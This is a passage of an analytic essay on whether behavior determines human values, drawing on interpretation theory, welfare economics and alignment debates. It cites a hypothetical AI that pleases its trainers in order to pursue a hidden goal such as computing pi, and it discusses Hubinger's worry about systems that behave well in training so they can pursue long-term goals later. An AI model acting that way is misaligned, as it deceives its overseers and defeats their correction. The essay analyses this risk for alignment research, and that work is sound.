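which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the new situation, minus the value of the old one. Zhu proves that brain measurements can separate two models that fit the same choices exactly when the models imply different patterns in such quantities. Existing studies of adolescents do not yet meet the conditions for doing this.

Suppose that they did, and that the second account turned out to be right. In Zhu's version of it, the smoker acts on the utility

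λu_L + (1 − λ)u_S,

where u_L is long-run utility, u_S is short-run utility, and λ is the weight on the long run. Say that a cigarette has a long-run utility of −5 and a short-run utility of 10, and that not smoking scores 0 on both. When λ is 0.8, the cigarette is worth −2 and the person declines it. When a cue lowers λ to 0.3, it is worth 5.5 and the person smokes. A perfect scanner could measure every one of these numbers. Someone would still have to decide whether the person's good is u_L, u_S, or the mixture that they act on, and Zhu shows that no data of any kind make that decision.

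In its assessment of the Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026, the British government chose to count health as the benefit and valued each year of life in full health at £70,000. It used no brain measurements. Zhu argues that such measurements could have strengthened the case for one account of why people start smoking, but could not have justified choosing health as the standard.

This supports the realist more than it may seem to. If the brain really has separate long-run and short-run parts, all that remains is to choose among a few items, which takes a bit or two. The facts would then determine nearly all the information in the split, although the last bit or two could reverse what a helper does.

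### Facts about wants and conclusions about what to do

Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that behavioral data cannot entail a normative conclusion, a point Armstrong and Mindermann took from Hume. When someone picks option A over option B, the choice may express a deep commitment, a passing whim, conformity, a misunderstanding of the options, or an attempt to influence what an AI system does later. The recorded choice is the same in every case, so Spizzirri concludes that more records of the same kind will not help.

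But these possibilities involve different psychological facts. A person who misunderstood the options will probably choose differently once somebody explains them, and a conformist will choose differently in private. So the examples show that one choice is consistent with many different wants, but other evidence might still settle what the person wants. Hume's gap is between what a person wants and what anyone ought to do about it. A realist can count the bits in someone's wants without crossing that gap, provided that "want" names a psychological state. The gap matters once someone treats the count as the size of the goal that an AI system ought to have.

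Spizzirri's other objection is that the thing whose bits we want to count may not exist. According to the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. A reward function scores everything on one scale, so if Berlin is right, no reward function represents a person's values completely. An article from the London School of Economics (LSE) makes the more modest claim that desires for health or for tasty food are vague, and that there may be several permissible ways of trading one off against the other. Someone who chooses inconsistently may be trading them off differently on different days, without making a mistake.

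Suppose the shopper's eight goods fall into four pairs. She ranks the pairs, but neither good in a pair is better than the other for her. There are 8!/2⁴ = 2,520 such rankings, so describing one takes 11.3 bits, while a complete ranking of the eight goods takes 15.3 bits. The extra four bits record an order within each pair that doesn't reflect anything she wants.

An AI system could keep the incomplete ranking. Spizzirri replies that the system must eventually act, and that picking one option brings back the weighting that pluralism rules out. He also thinks preferences about preferences don't help, because they are values too and can conflict in the same way. His objection to keeping the ranking incomplete is weak for tea and coffee, where a shopper with no preference loses nothing if her friend tosses a coin. It is stronger for liberty and safety, where either choice gives up something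 important, so the extra bits supplied by whoever built the system matter a great deal.

### Charity in interpretation

Philosophers of language and mind have worked on a more general form of the problem. In *Radical interpretation*, Lewis (1974) supposes that we know every physical fact about a man named Karl, including his history and how his states depend on one another, and asks how we could work out what he believes, what he desires and what his words mean. Lewis's interpreter knows far more than Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, who sees only a policy, but still needs principles that connect physical facts to mental ones.

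Two of these principles directly concern wants. The rationalization principle is that Karl's beliefs and desires should make sense of his behavior as an attempt to get what he desires. The principle of charity is that Karl should believe and desire roughly what we would in his place. The philosopher Donald Davidson defended a version of charity that treats people as largely rational and most of their beliefs as true.

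Charity easily rules out some strange splits, because none of us in the shopper's place would have no wants at all or want the goods we like least. The chocolate buyer is a harder case. The rationalization principle favors the reading in which he wants to pay £1 after a low number on the wheel and £3 after a high one, since he then always gets exactly what he wants. Charity about desires favors the reading in which he wants to pay £2, since few of us would want the price we pay to depend on a wheel. The two principles conflict, so the result depends on how much weight each one gets.

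One view is that the principles themselves are not arbitrary because they are part of what "belief" and "desire" mean, so a state that badly violated them would not count as a desire. Similarly, whether a figure is a triangle depends on the meaning of "triangle" as well as on its sides, and nobody calls that arbitrary. On this view, the second claim is false even though the first is true. The meaning of "desire" might still be too loose to settle every case. The view that there is never a single correct way to determine what someone means and believes goes back to W. V. Quine and Davidson, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*.

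In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) later conceded that he had posed the problem too individualistically. His question would have been right if Karl were a unique being, but there are others of Karl's kind. The bits needed to describe what they have in common can therefore be divided among them. If a description of how human beings in general want things and make mistakes took a million bits, and it helped to interpret 8 billion people, it would add about 1/8,000 of a bit per person.

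### Welfare without a split

Welfare economists, who need to know what makes people better off, face the same difficulty whenever choices are inconsistent. Bernheim and Rangel, in *Beyond revealed preference*, try to do without a split. They rank x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. Under weak assumptions, this ranking contains no cycles, and it ranks as many pairs as possible without ever overruling a choice. The abstract of *Behavioral Welfare Economics* presents it as an advantage that the approach makes no unverifiable assumptions about people's underlying objectives.

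The criterion ranks two goods as the shopper does when the sales banner does not affect the pair, because she then always takes the better one. It leaves an affected pair unranked, because she sometimes takes each good. If the banner affects tea and coffee, the criterion leaves them unranked even if she always takes tea over cocoa and cocoa over coffee. Ranking tea above coffee would overrule her choice on the occasions when she takes coffee.

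The result is the same pattern of arrows that described her choices under the banner. It takes 39.5 bits, which is more than the 15.3 bits for her ranking and less than the 43.3 bits for everything she does. A short program can compute the pattern from her behavior. We can therefore count bits without choosing a split, but if the banner affects 14 of the 28 pairs, the result gives no guidance on those 14.

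The criterion does worse with the chocolate buyer. Suppose he can always offer £1, £2 or £3, but only ever offers £1 or £3. Because he never chooses £2 when £1 and £3 are available, the criterion ranks both above £2. If anchoring is an error and he wants to pay £2, the criterion ranks the best offer last. Bernheim and Rangel's approach lets economists set aside choices when there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. That could correct the ranking, but someone would first have to decide which choices to set aside.

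Other behavioral economists try to reconstruct the preferences a person would have without errors of reasoning. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object that this assumes a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. One of their examples is an experiment with coffee mugs. Students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already had a mug and could sell it valued it at $7.12. The difference seems irrational, but we cannot tell from it whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

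They also imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner is Joe with the same feelings but perfect information, attention, intelligence and self-control. He knows how good the fruit would be for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts do not settle which is better overall, he may still feel drawn to whichever is more prominent, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. In that case, removing Joe's errors would not reveal a stable preference, because Joe has none.

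The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied with the example of a woman who cares about her health, knows that sugar binges are bad for it, and regrets each one. He argued that we can say she would prefer fruit if she were fully rational, without supposing that a rational agent lives inside her. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *'On the Econ within'*, answered that the example makes sense only if one assumes such an agent. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, defends theories that base welfare on informed preferences against this and other objections.

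Hausman seems right about the binges. The binge eater's concern for her health, her knowledge and her regret all count against bingeing, and we can ask which preferences would fit with these attitudes, whatever mechanism produced them. But this works only when the rest of a person's attitudes favor one preference over another. Joe could become consistent by always taking the cake or by always taking the fruit, and nothing else about him favors either.

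Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are fairly uncontroversial, such as when customers pay more for the same electricity because the tariffs are confusing. The second claim is therefore too strong for electricity, though it may be true for Joe's cake. A count of the bits in someone's values should give a definite figure where attitudes agree and leave the rest open.

### The argument that training supplies too few bits

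One argument for pessimism about alignment is that specifying human values takes more bits than training provides. Whether this is true can depend on the split. In the shop with 1,000 goods, the shopper's wants take about 8,500 bits to specify if the display effect is an error, and about 508,000 if everything she does reflects what she wants. A set of 100,000 yes-or-no labels provides at most 100,000 bits, which is enough for the first reward function if the labels don't overlap much, but far too few for the second.

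For any split close to the minimum length, the reward function also takes at most slightly more bits than the behavior. This upper limit works against the argument that values are too big to learn. If training supplies enough information to learn what people do, it supplies at least as many bits as such a reward function needs. Anyone making the argument must hold that human behavior is also too big to learn, or that the intended split is much longer than the behavior.

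The second option leads to a better version of the argument. If Conjecture 9 is true, some information about what people want is not in their behavior, and recording more behavior will never supply it. This version does not require values to contain many bits, because one missing bit is enough if it determines whether a helper follows a ranking or its reverse. But the argument applies only to systems that learn from behavior alone, since trainers can supply the missing bits by labeling mistakes or rewarding good results.

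Participants in an online discussion of the complexity of values disagreed about how far training does this. One argued that reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not wrong preferences. A system that reasons badly about economics, they said, will probably reason badly about astrophysics too and do worse at both, whereas caring about the wrong things need not make it worse at either. Another replied that trainers decide what to reward. If half the training examples reward good conduct, training penalizes bad conduct just as much as false beliefs.

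The first participant answered with the example of an AI system that wants to calculate digits of pi and believes that pleasing its trainers will help. It acts well in training and receives the same rewards as a system that wants to act well. Examples on which the two goals lead to the same action provide zero bits about which one the system has, so the goals are non-identifiable. This problem is about the AI system's goals rather than people's, and it remains whichever split of human behavior the trainers prefer.

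### The argument that values are simple

A small K(R) provides almost no support for the opposite argument, that alignment should be easy because values are simple. Wanting nothing is even simpler, and the negation of the intended reward function is about as simple as the original.

A more careful version of the argument assumes that someone already has a trained model, and counts only the description, perhaps a short one, needed to pick out what people want. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the length of this description matters only in comparison with the lengths for rival goals. The better a model represents the world, the fewer bits it takes to pick out anything in it, including goals that we do not want. If training tends to find the simplest goal that fits the data, making every goal simpler by the same amount does not change which goal it tends to find.

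For example, suppose the intended goal takes 240 bits to describe given the model, and a rival that fits the training data equally well takes 200. Under a simplicity prior, the rival is 2^40 (about a trillion) times as probable. If a better model cuts the two lengths to 120 and 80 bits, the intended goal becomes much simpler, but the rival is still 2^40 times as probable because the difference is still 40 bits.

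The number of rivals matters too. Hubinger worries that a system with almost any long-term goal might behave well in training so that it can pursue that goal later. Suppose each such goal takes 30 bits more than the intended one, but there are 2^50 of them. Together they are then about a million (2^20) times as probable as the intended goal. So the argument for optimism can fail even if the best-known rival takes more bits than the intended goal.

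Training does not just draw a goal from a simplicity prior. Hubinger allowed for chance and for the path that training takes. Taylor notes that gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts a system step by step toward solving its immediate problems, which may make long-term scheming less likely than a random draw would. The example shows only that a small bit count does not justify optimism unless we also know the counts for the rival goals.

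The choice of split affects this comparison because it decides which goal is the target and which are rivals. Consider a model that predicts the chocolate buyer perfectly. "Offer whatever he would offer" is a short instruction for it. "Offer what he wants to pay" is probably longer, because it needs a way to tell wants from errors. The shorter instruction is the target if anchoring is a want, but if anchoring is an error, it is a rival that has the advantage of being simpler. Hubinger made the related observation that the success of language models suggests a goal of pure prediction is comparatively simple, and probably simpler to pick out than human values.

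The negated reward function is less of a problem when training an AI system than when interpreting human behavior. Someone observing a person cannot rule out that the person has the negated reward function and always picks the worst action according to it. But an AI system that has the negated goal and is good at pursuing its goals will offer anything but £2, and trainers who reward £2 will notice at once. The dangerous alternatives are goals that agree with the target in training and differ from it later.

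### Plentiful bits that nobody knows how to use

Perhaps we already have enough bits about human values, and the difficulty is in using them. In the discussion with Wentworth, one participant argued that a camera pointed at almost anything in today's world gives information about human values, as does nearly any page on the internet, but that we lack a way to turn this information into a system that has a particular effect on the world. The participant compared this to having a very fast connection to someone who speaks another language, where more bandwidth won't help because the problem is translation.

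Wentworth replied that a bit is, by definition, the ability to cut a range of possibilities in half. If we can't use some data to narrow down what people value, that data gives us no information about their values.

The objector is right under the technical definitions. An encrypted letter can contain a lot of information about its subject even if nobody can read it. Similarly, K(R | E) is small whenever some short program computes the reward function R from the evidence E, even if nobody has found that program or knows how to look for it. Wentworth's point is better as practical advice, since data we can't interpret won't help us build anything.

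The translation has two steps, and only the first involves the split. First, a program has to infer the chocolate buyer's wants from the internet, and for that it needs an assumption about which of his acts are errors. Then somebody has to make an AI system pursue the inferred wants.

Taylor gives an example of how this could go wrong even with a correct description. Alice wants good food in her stomach. If Bob adopts the goal "good food in my stomach", he eats well and Alice goes hungry. He has to convert her goal into his own terms, which is easy for food and much harder for something like her taste in art. A complete and accurate reward function would still need this conversion, along with a training method that reliably installs the goal.

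### When an AI system needs a split

Many AI systems learn from approval rather than from an account of what people want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns scores that predict their choices. The usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))),

where r_A and r_B are the scores. If A scores one point more than B, the rater should prefer it about 73 percent of the time. Adding 100 to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, so the comparisons reveal only differences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that the method can produce useful behavior even though the data only partly identify the reward. It adds that optimizing for preferences is not the same as working out what makes people better off.

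Such a system does not need anyone to write down a split. Its target is raters' approval of answers, and a description of that approval is part of a description of their behavior. The designers have still adopted a split, because they treat ratings as wants, much as the reading in which the shopper wants everything treats her purchases as wants.

That can cause trouble when, for example, raters judge offers for the chocolate bar just after watching the wheel. They may approve of £1 after a low number and £3 after a high one, and the system will learn to anchor. If the designers hide the wheel, the raters may approve of £2 every time. The one-sentence instruction to hide the wheel serves as a normative assumption. Zhu points out more generally that a reward signal inside an artificial system is a computed quantity, like activity in a brain, and that using it as a measure of someone's good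 requires a separate argument.

Armstrong and Mindermann list three situations in which researchers usually prefer to learn a reward function rather than copy behavior: when a system has to outperform people, when it has to work in new environments, and when people need to understand its aims. Approval is a poor substitute in the first situation. A rater who can't see the flaw in either of two investment plans will tend to approve the more persuasive one. To do better, a system has to estimate what the rater would choose if they fully understood both plans, which means treating some of their approvals as mistakes.

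New environments raise the same problem as the jammed gym door. Rawat and Rust observe that economists and machine learning researchers make different assumptions to resolve the ambiguity because their fields have different goals. Someone who only wants a system to repeat approved behavior in familiar conditions can leave much of the ambiguity unresolved.

A more modest aim is to build a system that does what a particular person meant by an instruction. One reader argued in a comment on Taylor's account that this is much simpler than giving a system human values, because people can correct its mistakes along the way. Taylor is less hopeful, since researchers have made little progress on specifying a system that reliably accepts correction. But the reader is right that this aim requires far less information about values. It still partly depends on the split. If someone asks for a train ticket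 for June 31, an assistant that asks whether they meant June 30 or July 1 has already treated the date as an error, but not the wish to travel.
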